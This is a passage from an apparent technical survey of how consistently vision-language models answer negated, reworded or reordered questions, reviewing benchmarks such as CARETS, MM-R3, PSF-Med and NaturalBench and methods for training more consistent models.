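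A better experiment would train LXMERT on some wordings of negation and test it on others. If it learned negation from questions containing "no" and then handled "isn't" and "without" equally well, the case for understanding would be much stronger. The rise to 90.5% is good evidence that the original fault lay in the training data, but it does little to show that the retrained model learned what negation means.

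### Errors in the annotations

Answers generated from scene graphs can be wrong because the people who annotate the photographs miss things. Bitton and colleagues measured the effect by asking crowd workers to answer 1,106 of the questions, half original and half changed. The workers' answers matched the recorded ones for 76.6% of the original questions and 72.3% of the changed ones. Bitton and colleagues traced 3.5 points of that difference to mismatches between photograph and graph, such as a visible object that the graph didn't list.

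The 76.6% is arguably the more troubling number, because it means people disagreed with the recorded answer to almost a quarter of GQA's own questions of these types. Some of the disagreement will be carelessness, and some will be ambiguity, which Bitton and colleagues suspected was more common in the questions that fit their templates. LXMERT, which had trained on GQA, got 83.9% on the originals, so it matched the annotations more often than people did. Part of what it learned was presumably how GQA's annotators tended to label things.

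*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked POPE, a benchmark used to test current VLMs. POPE asks "Is there a ... in the image?" about three objects that are present and three that are absent in each of 500 photographs. The recorded answers came from existing annotations of 80 kinds of object. Two people relabeled every photograph. Of the recorded "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, as when a scooter had been labeled a motorcycle or a teddy bear might count as a bear. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

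The errors among the "no" questions are relevant to how CARETS samples its false objects. POPE has three versions, each choosing absent objects differently. When the choice was random, 0.3% of the "no" answers were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous. When it favored objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, 2.2% were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous. Plausible false objects make the answer harder to guess, but they are also more likely to be in the photograph, partly hidden and missed by the annotator.

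Small error rates in a benchmark's answers can reorder models with similar scores. On POPE's main score, averaged over its three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first of 17 VLMs to tenth after Neuhaus and Hein corrected the answers and dropped the ambiguous questions. The larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

Annotation errors affect self-consistency much less than accuracy, because an object missing from the graph doesn't change the relation between a question and its negation. Questions that list options are an exception. If the vehicle labeled a van is really a bus, then "a van or a truck?" has no right answer, and a model that switches between the two is not necessarily inconsistent about what the image shows.

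Mistakes in the annotations hardly matter for the old models, because they cannot explain a consistency of 28% on negation, but they would matter for a model that got nearly everything right. If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 100% on self-consistency but 95% on accuracy, and the missing 5% of accuracy would look like errors of perception.

### Template wording and current models

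The other limitation is the range of language. Nearly 200 templates is a lot for one test suite, but it covers very few of the ways people ask about pictures. Templates also produce only tidy sentences, so they leave out the vague, misspelled or roundabout questions that a real user might ask. Good scores on such pairs therefore would not show that a model is stable in ordinary use. Bad scores are more informative, because a model that does poorly on clean template sentences is unlikely to do better with messier ones.

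The design is still in use. *FG-GraphBench* (2026) generates questions about relations between objects with templates modeled on GQA's, and makes its "no" cases by altering an object or a relation so that the graph no longer supports the statement. It tries to fix both weaknesses of the older work by using verified graphs and having a VLM, Qwen3.7-Plus, rewrite ungrammatical or unnatural questions. The answers still come from the graph, but a rewritten question may differ slightly in meaning from the one the program answered.

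Nobody appears to have published CARETS results for the VLMs of 2025 or 2026 to compare with the scores of the six older models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) describes CARETS among earlier work, but tests its VLMs on rephrased questions from other benchmarks.

The closest thing to a rerun is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which negated open-ended questions from GQA and five other benchmarks. Like Jimenez and colleagues, they relied on structured data to get the logic right. They used GQA's program for each question to identify the relation to negate, so that "What is the color of the clean shirt?" became "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" and the negation did not attach to "clean". They made four versions of each question, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means",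 and then checked every pair for grammar, ambiguity and meaning. About 17% of the pairs across the six benchmarks failed the check.

Each model's score is how often its answer changed when a question it had answered correctly was negated. On GQA, Gemma 3 changed its answer 46.3% of the time in its 4B version, 58.3% in the 12B and 77.5% in the 27B. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 73.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 61.4%. Otherwise, the model gave the same answer to both questions, such as "blue" when asked what color the shirt is and again when asked what color it is not.

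These are poor results for an easy task. Any color except the shirt's actual color correctly answers the negated question, so naming a color at random without looking at the photograph would succeed far more than 74% of the time. But people rarely ask what color a shirt is not, and a model that answers "blue" may be treating the "not" as a mistake, much as a helpful listener would. Negated yes/no questions are more natural, and these results do not show how current VLMs would handle them.

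Running CARETS today would be fairly easy, because Jimenez and colleagues released it for others to use. The main difficulty would be scoring. A VLM asked "Are there no apples in this picture?" about an empty table may well reply "No, there are no apples." The statement is right, but a program that reads only the first word would record that there are apples. A tester would have to score the statement after the "no" or tell the model in advance how to answer. It would also be hard to rule out that a VLM had seen GQA's questions and photographs during training, since they have been public since 2019.

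## Rewording existing questions

Researchers can take an existing dataset of questions that people asked, have people or a language model reword them, check that the meaning is unchanged, and compare a model's answers to the different wordings. These questions sound more natural than ones generated from templates, as in CARETS, but researchers can be less sure that two wordings mean the same thing, because whoever checked them may have misjudged.

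### Rewordings written by people

Shah and colleagues used human annotators to write and check the rewordings in their 2019 dataset, VQA-Rephrasings. They drew 40,504 questions, each about a different image, from the balanced VQA dataset. Annotators first saw a question with its correct answer and wrote new wordings that would have the same answer. In a second stage, annotators compared each new wording with the original and rejected it if the two would plausibly have different answers or if the grammar was wrong. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (1.1%), which the researchers sent back for another attempt.

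Models did much worse when they had to get every wording right. MUTAN, the weakest of the four models tested, answered all four wordings correctly for 32.8% of the questions. BUTD, which won the 2017 VQA Challenge, did so for 34.5%; Pythia, the 2018 winner, for 39.5%; and BAN for 39.9%. These figures are probably approximate, because MUTAN's published scores for three and four correct wordings imply a score of at least 45.1% for two, but the published figure is 43.6%.

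MUTAN's accuracy was 59.1% on the original questions and 46.9% on the rewordings. Some of that 12-point gap may have causes other than self-contradiction. The model had trained on questions in the original style, and the rewordings were longer, averaging 7.2 words against 6.3. The scoring also used the ten answers that people had given to the original wording, which may fit the new wording less well.

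Showing annotators the correct answer also has a drawback, because a reworded question can have the same answer but a different meaning. If a photograph shows a man on a horse, "What is the man riding?" and "What animal is in the picture?" have the same answer. But a model that answers "a motorcycle" to the first and "a dog" to the second has made two mistakes without contradicting itself. The second stage should catch such a pair, but only if the annotator thinks about other possible pictures.

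### Rewordings written by a language model

Rewording questions by hand is slow, so most later studies use language models. For the rewording part of *MM-R3*, Chou and colleagues took questions longer than ten words from two datasets, one about infographics and one that requires outside knowledge. They gave GPT-3.5 each question with its answer and asked for three rewordings with the same answer. This produced 3,516 reworded questions about 760 images.

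The table sets the results for six of the nine models beside their results when they answered the identical question four times.

| Model | Agreement, same question repeated | Agreement, reworded | Accuracy, same question repeated | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 48.2% | 30.3% | 25.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5M | 100% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.3% | 55.3% | 52.1% | 36.3% |
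| GPT-4V | 76.1% | 55.3% | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini | 86.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 60.9% | 57.1% | 47.0% |

BLIP-2 and LLaVA ran at a temperature of 0, so all of their inconsistency came from rewording. GPT-4o gave varying answers even when the question was identical. Its agreement across rewordings was 60.9%, and of the 39-point shortfall from full agreement, about 15 points were noise and about 25 came from rewording. LLaVA's agreement was 48.5%, and its whole 52-point shortfall came from rewording. LLaVA was therefore about twice as sensitive to wording as GPT-4o, a larger difference than the agreement scores suggest.

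Accuracy also fell for all nine models. The models may have handled GPT-3.5's longer, stiffer sentences less well, or some of the rewordings may have changed the correct answer.

Consistency scores are much higher on multiple-choice questions. *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage pour la tâche de question-réponse* (Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh, 2025), a conference paper presented again in French at a 2026 workshop, tests two models on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with two to four options each. The models are LLaVA and MM-CoT, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers had ChatGPT-3.5 write five rewordings of every question and checked them by hand. Separately, they tried every possible order of the options. Across rewordings, LLaVA gave its original answer 87.5% of the time and MM-CoT 91.8%.

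Both models had trained on ScienceQA and answered over 90% of the questions correctly, which limits how inconsistent they could be. They also had to choose from a short list of answers, so they couldn't phrase the same answer in two ways. LLaVA's scores of 48.5% and 87.5% therefore depend as much on the two tests as on the model.

Quan and colleagues conclude that rewording disrupts models more than reordering does, because agreement was higher across reorderings, at 89.1% for LLaVA and 94.1% for MM-CoT. However, this was true only of two-option questions, which made up just over half of the test. With three or four options, reordering disrupted both models more. On three-option questions, for example, LLaVA kept its answer 74.2% of the time under reordering and 87.1% under rewording. LLaVA's agreement under rewording was similar for questions with an image (88.0%) and without one (89.0%),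 which suggests that much of the instability comes from how the model processes language.

### Rewordings that change the question

The main weakness of this design is that an answer may change because the rewording changed the question. Chou and colleagues had people judge 300 of GPT-3.5's rewordings, and the judges found 93% equivalent to the original. The researchers also had a VLM, InternVL-26B, check all of the rewordings, and it accepted 88%.

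Their own examples show how rewording can change the meaning. One question is why horses wear green fabric "around their ankles", and the rewordings replace "ankles" with "lower legs" and "hooves". BLIP-2 answered, in order, that the fabric protected the horses from splinters, that it protected their legs, and that it made the hooves more visible. The last two answers follow the changed nouns, so the model was responding partly to the change in meaning.

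Another question asks what material some vessels are made of. LLaVA, BLIP-3 and mPLUG-Owl2 all answered "copper" to two wordings and "yes" to a third, which begins "Can you identify the material". A person would recognize the third as a request for the material's name, so it is fair to count "yes" as a failure. But the models failed to handle an indirect request, and their answers don't conflict about what the vessels are made of.

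Faulty rewordings cannot explain all of the inconsistency in *MM-R3*. If 7% of the rewordings changed the meaning, at most 14% of the pairs contain a faulty one. If GPT-4o disagreed with itself on all of those pairs, and agreed on the others as often as it did when the question was identical, its agreement would be 73%, but *MM-R3* reports 60.9%. Faulty rewordings therefore account for at most 12 of the 25 points that GPT-4o lost, or 20 using InternVL's figure of 12% faulty. For LLaVA, the limits are 14 and 24 of the 52 points lost. Most of LLaVA's sensitivity to wording is therefore real, but whether most of GPT-4o's is real depends on which estimate of faulty rewordings is right.

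Later studies check equivalence in different ways. *RECAP* (2026) used GPT-4 to reword each question in HallusionBench five times, with instructions to make the wording as different as possible. HallusionBench tests whether VLMs report things that aren't there. The researchers read a fifth of the rewordings and rejected about 8% of those for changing the answer or adding ambiguity. If they did not check the rest, roughly 6% of the final set would have the same faults.

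*PSF-Med* uses a stricter rule, keeping a rewording only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray, not just the one in question. This excludes "Can X be ruled out?" as a rewording of "Is there X?", because the answer to one can be "no" when the answer to the other is "yes". GPT-5-mini applied the rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 pairs.

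Some of the remaining pairs may not be equivalent. Models changed their answers for 6–8% of the rewordings that only swapped in a synonym, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly", and for 10–15% of those that rearranged the sentence. The rate was 25–35% when "Is there X?" was reworded to something like "Is there any sign of X?". But a radiologist who sees a faint line on the film could reasonably answer "no" to "Is there X?" and "yes" to "Is there any sign of X?", because a sign of a condition is weaker evidence than the condition itself. The rewordings that changed the most answers are therefore also among those whose equivalence is most doubtful.

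In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite questions about 540 images to be harder and more dependent on the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 64.6% on the original questions to 41.7% on the rewritten ones, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 61.1% to 46.3%. They describe their benchmark as controlling for phrasing, but a second model rated the similarity of the original and rewritten questions at only 1.86 out of 5, so these are new questions about the same images. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of text-only models, points out that a changed answer is not evidence about wording if the rewriting altered the task.

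### Equivalent descriptions of a scene

Using descriptions that imply each other avoids the need to judge whether two wordings are equivalent. If a blender is to the left of a cupcake, the cupcake must be to the right of the blender. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a test called TableTest on this principle in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*. They rendered 4,032 images covering every pairing of 64 everyday objects, placed side by side on a table, so they knew the correct answers without annotation. They tested Llama 3.2, Idefics2 and InstructBLIP, three open models that are now old. Each model could name at least 96% of the objects when it saw them alone.

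The change closest to a pure rewording had a small effect on accuracy. When the models judged statements as true or false, they were right 79% of the time if the statement used "left" and 75% if it used "right". But average accuracy can stay similar even when many individual answers change. Khemlani and colleagues do not report how often a model's answers to two equivalent statements about the same image agreed, so the four-point difference is only a lower limit on how often the answers disagreed.

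Other variations mattered more:

| Variation | Accuracy, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Judging a true statement / a false statement | 88% / 66% |
| Filling the blank in "The A is to the [blank] of the B", left-hand object first / second | 81% / 60% |
| "Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B?", correct relation named first / second | 88–89% / 66–70% |

These averages hide differences between the models. In the fill-in task, InstructBLIP got 92% right when the left-hand object came first and 12% when it came second. The correct word was "left" in the first case and "right" in the second, so a model that nearly always wrote "left" would get about these scores. Idefics2 had the opposite but smaller gap, with 76% and 93%, and Llama 3.2 did equally well on both. On the questions that named both relations, Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time, so almost all of the difference came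 from the other two models.

Khemlani and colleagues suspected that models were choosing the relation they read first. To test this, they added an irrelevant option, "inside of". If they were right, it would have attracted more wrong answers at the start of the list than at the end, but accuracy was no lower with it first (74%) than last (71%).

The format of the task made the biggest difference. Llama 3.2 scored 98% when choosing between left and right, but 26% when filling in both objects in "The [blank] is to the left of the [blank]". It scored 96% on the same sentence when given a written description of the scene instead of the picture, so it could handle the format. Testing the model on only one of these tasks would have given a very misleading measure of its ability to tell left from right.

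These descriptions also may not be equivalent because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the object's own left, which are opposite sides when a telephone faces the viewer. According to *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), most VLMs clearly prefer the viewer's perspective, as English speakers usually do, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain much of the TableTest results.

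Equivalence is harder to guarantee when it depends on knowledge of the world. The benchmark in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* pairs "Has the batter hit the ball?" with "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?". A ball he has hit should be flying away from him, but a ball he missed also flies away once it has passed him, so a model that answers "no" and "away" hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. People checked every pair in this benchmark against its image, so the recorded answers should be consistent with each other, but a model's wrong answers may be too.

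### Newer models

VLMs are still sensitive to rewording in tests published in 2026, but how sensitive depends heavily on the subject. They are least sensitive on simple color questions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares eight wordings of "What color is the …?", such as "Identify the color" and "What is the color of the … shown here?". On average, three models' answers matched their answers to the basic wording 93.9% of the time, and all eight wordings produced the same answer in 81.7% of cases. If changes in the answer had been independent across wordings, all eight would have agreed in only about 64% of cases, so the instability is concentrated on certain images, as it was on certain questions in *PSF-Med*.

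InternVL-26B was less stable, and its responses matched its basic answer 80% of the time. It went by what the picture showed in only 55–57% of cases when the wording began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", compared with more than 76% for the other wordings. Both are indirect requests, like the one about the copper vessels.

In medicine, several studies found that rewording questions barely affects accuracy but changes many of the answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tests four systems on microscope slides. Rewording did not measurably affect their accuracy but changed 8–23% of their answers. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording changed 5–22% of the answers about how suspicious a mammogram looked and 3–38% of those about breast density. The model InternVL changed 37.6% of its density answers, yet its accuracy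 rose by only 1.3 points. Most of the changes in this study were from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

*PSF-Med* tested two commercial models on its 500 hardest questions and found flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose the questions on which the most models had changed their answers. On the paired reasoning questions in *Be Consistent!*, GPT-4.1 got both answers right in 71.0% of the pairs and exactly one right in 23.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, with 70.8% and 25.0%. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the largest commercial models of 2026, so how much they have improved is unknown.

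A low flip rate may also mean that a model isn't using the image. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B changed its answers to 9.4% of the questions about whether a condition was present, and the smaller MedGemma-4B to 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank gray image, the larger model gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, and the smaller one 66.4%. Part of the larger model's stability apparently came from guessing from the question alone, which is easy to do consistently.

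### Training models to answer consistently

Shah and colleagues proposed a way to make models more consistent without collecting any new rewordings, called cycle-consistency training. It has the model practice on rewordings that a second network generates:

1. The VQA model answers the original question.
2. The second network writes a new question from the image and the answer. It receives the probabilities that the model gave to all possible answers, along with the parts of the image that the model relied on. The training penalizes it for departing from the original question.
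3. The VQA model answers the new question, and the training penalizes it if this answer isn't the correct answer to the original.

Training minimizes the sum of the error in the first answer, the error in the generated question, and half the error in the second answer.

The generated questions are often bad, so Shah and colleagues kept one only if the VQA model answered it correctly or if its numerical representation had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the original. They also switched on the third step only after 5,500 rounds of training, because two untrained networks could otherwise produce outputs that were consistent but meaningless.

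Without the filter, the third step lowered BUTD's accuracy on the standard VQA validation set from 65.1% to 60.8%, but with it accuracy rose to 65.5%. Pythia and BAN showed the same pattern. Faulty rewordings are therefore a problem in training as well as in testing, because forcing a model to give the same answer to questions with different meanings makes it less accurate.

With the full method, the share of questions that BUTD answered correctly in all four wordings rose from 34.5% to 42.6%. Pythia's share rose from 39.5% to 44.3%, and BAN's from 39.9% to 48.2%. Their accuracy on the rewordings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, but their right answers were more often to wordings of the same question, as expected if the models had become more consistent.

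Chou and colleagues tried a simpler method for VLMs. They left the model unchanged and trained a small added network, an adapter, between the part that encodes the image and question and the part that writes the answer. The adapter condenses the encoded input into a short prefix and places this in front of the original input. They trained it on 16,894 reworded questions that did not overlap with the test set.

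The adapter raised BLIP-2's consistency on reworded questions from 48.2% to 58.0%, while accuracy fell from 25.1% to 24.1%. For example, BLIP-2 originally answered the question about the copper vessels with "stainless steel", "copper" and "stainless steel". With the adapter, it answered "stainless steel" all three times, which made its answers consistent but removed the only correct one.

With the adapter, LLaVA's consistency rose from 32.5% to 42.5% and its accuracy from 26.9% to 28.7%. But LLaVA scored 48.5% on consistency without the adapter in the main comparison, so the two tests must have differed in some setting. Because that score is higher than the 42.5% with the adapter, it is hard to say how much the adapter helped.

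The results in *Be Consistent!* are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of equivalent questions about 5,000 photographs, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on them with the combined reward for accuracy and agreement. Consistency rose from 41.9% to 69.3%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 33.2% to 64.4%. The agreement reward alone gave 67.1% and 61.7%, so rewarding agreement raised accuracy too. The choice of training questions mattered more than either reward. With questions from another dataset, the model reached only 49.9% and 41.7%. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice on questions like those in the test, but accuracy on V*Bench, a separate benchmark, also rose from 64.4% to 80.2%.

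*PSF-Med* traces part of MedGemma-4B's inconsistency to a single internal feature that responds to formal language. "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" activates it strongly and makes the model more cautious, while a casual question about a "big heart" hardly activates it and makes the model more likely to say yes. Switching the feature off lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%.

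A cruder fix is to rewrite every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before giving it to the model. This lowered the flip rate only to 12.4%. The model ran at a temperature of 0, so the rewritten questions must still have differed, probably because they used different names for the same finding, such as "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung".

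## Changing the order of answer options, images and questions

Without changing a question's wording, a tester can reorder the answer options, place the question before or after the image, or reorder the images when there are several. The answer should stay the same each time, so these are all invariance tests. They avoid the main weakness of rewording, which is that someone has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. CARETS tests only the order of answer options.

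### Rotating the answer options

Four answer options can be ordered in 24 ways, so testing every order takes 24 runs per question. Cyclic rotation reduces this to four runs. The tester moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until each option has been in each position once.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from a school science test. The question has no image and asks which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. They put it to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, after rounding its weights to 4 bits to save memory.

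| Position A | Position B | Position C | Position D | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flashlights | hats | raincoats | insect spray | A, flashlights (right) |
| hats | raincoats | insect spray | flashlights | A, hats (wrong) |
| raincoats | insect spray | flashlights | hats | A, raincoats (wrong) |
| insect spray | flashlights | hats | raincoats | A, insect spray (wrong) |

The model chose position A every time, so it recommended four different things. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts changes by content, so this question counts as a full flip in the flip rate. A test that used only the first order would have marked the model right.

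When Khan and colleagues averaged the rounded model's probabilities over the four rotations, the correct answer, flashlights, still came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option. Averaging cancels a preference for position A because each option appears there once. They chose this question to illustrate the pattern, but order sensitivity was common across their 1,200 text questions. The rounded model changed its answer under at least one of eight orders on 93% of them, and the unrounded model did so on 77%.

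*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024), a study of text models, points out that a model with no overall bias towards any position can still be sensitive to the order of the options, although a model whose answers never depend on order cannot have such a bias. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) give an example with an image in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 answered "Mickey Mouse" when asked which cartoon character was on a clock, but changed its answer to "Bugs Bunny" after the researchers rearranged the three wrong options and left Mickey Mouse in second place.

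Lettered options add a further difficulty, because the model has to match its choice to the right letter. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 191 questions about small details in photographs, using every possible order of the options. When the model answered with a letter, it chose the same option in all orders for 17.3% of the questions. This rose to 46.1% when they scored the text of each option instead of its letter, and to 61.3% when they also removed the letters from the prompt. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the answer format.

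Ok and colleagues connect the flip rate to positional bias with a simple identity. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

unevenness of the letters chosen = flip rate × positional skew.

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and positional skew is the same quantity for the flipped questions alone. Unevenness equals the flip rate times the skew because a question with a stable answer contributes one answer to each letter, so only flipped questions can make the shares uneven. A model with a flip rate of 60% and a skew of 0.05 has the same unevenness (0.03) as one with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.3. A single bias score therefore doesn't distinguish these models, although the first often changes its answer and only mildly favors certain letters, while the second rarely changes its answer but strongly favors certain letters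 when it does.

### How often reordering the options changes an answer

*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind for VLMs. According to Cheng and colleagues, it counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly in every order tried. Smaller models in a family were generally more vulnerable to reordering.

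Newer models also change their answers when the options are reordered. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 models in May 2026, showing each question in six orders. Reordering the options changed GPT-5.5's answer to 9% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 11% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 13%. The rate was 27% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-VL and 79% for the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The average over all 18 models was 36%.

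These rates combine results from two text-only datasets and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. In a smaller experiment on 50 or 100 questions per dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rates were 6% and 10% on the text datasets and 29% on MathVision. The combined rates probably understate how often these models change their answers to questions with images, although MathVision's difficulty could also explain the gap.

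Some of the flips are noise. When Paruchuri and colleagues ran the two Gemini models six times on the same order at a temperature of 0, the answers still varied, because a commercial service's output can vary slightly between runs even at that setting. On one of the text datasets, reordering accounted for 51% to 75% of the flip rate, and the rest appeared without any reordering.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on images in *Seeing Is Locating*. They studied decision models, which return a probability for each label on a supplied list instead of writing text. The models sorted everyday photographs into 100 concepts, satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and photographs of animals and plants into species, with 20 candidates each. The researchers shuffled the labels three times.

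Four open decision models gave the same answer under all three shuffles for 66% to 80% of the images, compared with only 55% and 57% for the two general models they were built from. Two commercial decision models, Jev-1.14 and GPT-6 Luna, did so for 68% and 51%. Accuracy typically varied by less than half a point between shuffles, so the average score did not show that between a fifth and a half of the answers had changed.

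Wongso and colleagues conclude that training a model to make decisions substantially reduces its sensitivity to order. That is plausible, but the two groups differ in more than training. The general models had to pick a letter, and the results for LLaVA-1.5 show how much that can hurt performance. Sieve-31B, one of the two decision models that scored 80%, also normally runs each question with two label orders.

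Decision models can also be more biased than ordinary language models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) used eight decision models as judges that choose the better of two responses. All eight had a position bias, while none of the ordinary language models from 2026 did. The paper recommends asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities.

### Why high accuracy hides position bias

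Suppose a model always picks position A when it doesn't know the answer. On an easy test with four options, where it knows 90% of the answers, its accuracy will be 92.5% and its flip rate 10%. On a hard test where it knows only 40%, its accuracy will be 55% and its flip rate 60%. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but it affects fewer answers on the easy test because the model guesses less often.

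On yes/no pairs, high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. Ok and colleagues extend that limit to any number of options. With K options in K rotations, N questions produce N × K answers, of which N × K × (1 − accuracy) are wrong. Only one option is right, so every flipped question must contain at least one wrong answer. Therefore

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is the average over all the rotations. With four options, a model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 20% of the questions, and one with 99% accuracy on at most 4%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of text questions from the law school admission test, shuffling the options changed the result on only 0.5–6.2% of the questions for leading models, but on 25–30% for small ones. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, so their accuracy didn't reveal the changes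 either.

The limit explains only part of the relationship between flip rate and accuracy. Across 41 versions of text-only models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the two, and the relationship held even where the limit was too loose to matter. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. Positional skew was much less closely related to accuracy, so it is the better measure of whether a model favors certain letters.

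A model can have a strong hidden preference for one answer position. Wongso and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna which of four nearly identical descriptions of a place had appeared word for word in a published dataset. The model had almost no basis for choosing, and it picked the first option in 97% of cases. Jev-1.14 did so in 51%.

Counting how often a model chooses each letter can reveal a bias that accuracy doesn't, but only if the tester knows how often each letter is correct. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system answered 42 of 50 text questions correctly and chose D, the last option, 22 times. That is nearly twice the 12 or 13 expected if the right answers were spread evenly. But only eight answers were wrong, so at least 14 of the 22 Ds were right, and part of the apparent bias came from the answer key. Rotating the options avoids this problem by placing the right answer in every position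 equally often.

### Putting the question before or after the image

A VLM receives the image and the question as one sequence, so one of them has to come first. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found that putting the question first usually makes VLMs perform worse, even though a person who knows what to look for can search a picture more efficiently.

Five open vision-language models were tested on NaturalBench, where each set consists of two questions asked about each of two images. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers both questions correctly for both images, so a model guessing between two answers would score about 6%.

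| Model | Question first | Question last | Loss from putting the question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 17.5 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 7.9 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | −0.6 points |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost nearly a quarter of its score. When the question came first, LLaVA-1.5 scored zero because it answered "yes" to everything. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, with scores for the two orders within half a point of each other on NaturalBench and two other benchmarks. It was by far the largest of the five models, but one exception isn't enough to show that size was the reason.

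The order matters because each piece of the input can draw on what came before it but not on what comes after. Abhinandan and colleagues found that when the question comes first, it influences how the model represents the image. In one example, a question about an adult chasing a child shifted parts of the image representation toward words such as "adult" and "chase". But hundreds of image pieces then separate the question from the point where the model starts its answer, and at that point the model gives little attention to the question. Its attention to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with the question last.

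Attention alone does not show what caused the answer, so they also blocked parts of it in Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no items. With the question last, blocking the answer's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the image did not lower accuracy. With the question first, blocking attention to the question made no difference, while blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. So when the question came first, the model answered largely from the image and made little direct use of the question.

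This suggests putting the question both before and after the image, so that the first copy guides how the model represents the image and the second is close to the answer. Repeating the question recovered most of the loss, and on the harder benchmarks the repeated prompts beat the better of the two single orders. The largest gain was 19 points on Winoground, a benchmark that tests whether a model can match similar captions to similar pictures. Repeating the image as well gave the best accuracy but made the input longer.

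*Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) attributes the same failure to a narrow region in the middle of the network, which it locates by copying internal values from one run of the model into another. It corrects the failure with test-time training, which adjusts the model when it is used instead of beforehand. Repeating the question is easier for an ordinary user to try because it needs no training.

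Accuracy alone can miss most of the effect of image position. *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) tested seven open VLMs on six multiple-choice datasets, placing the image at four different positions in the prompt and keeping the options in a fixed order. The models chose the letter with the highest probability, so there was no random sampling.

| Place of the image | Answers that differ from image first | Accuracy |
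|---|---|---|
| Before everything | – | 70.8% |
| Between the instruction and the question | 4.2% | 70.9% |
| Between the question and the options | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| After everything | 41.0% | 52.2% |

These averages combine very different models. Moving the image to the end changed 27.6% of answers from the four Qwen models and 58.9% from the other three. On a set of pet photographs, the accuracy of those three fell from 57.4% to 4.3%.

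The EuroSAT satellite images gave the opposite result. The Qwen models' accuracy was 47.9% with the image first and 48.5% with the image last, but 34.4% of their answers changed between the two orders.

### Reordering several images

Changing the order of several images can change the correct answer to a question, because people often refer to images by position, as in "the second image". Paruchuri and colleagues discarded 52 of the 70 questions from Mantis-Eval for this reason, but only 5 of 200 from the other dataset they used, MedFrameQA, which asks about sets of medical images.

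On the remaining questions, reordering the images changed the answer 24% of the time on average across the 18 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate at 10%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 13%. On MedFrameQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed 3% of its answers when the order stayed the same, so about a third of the changes after reordering could be noise. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash changed 14% of its answers with reordering and 10% without, so most of its changes could be noise.

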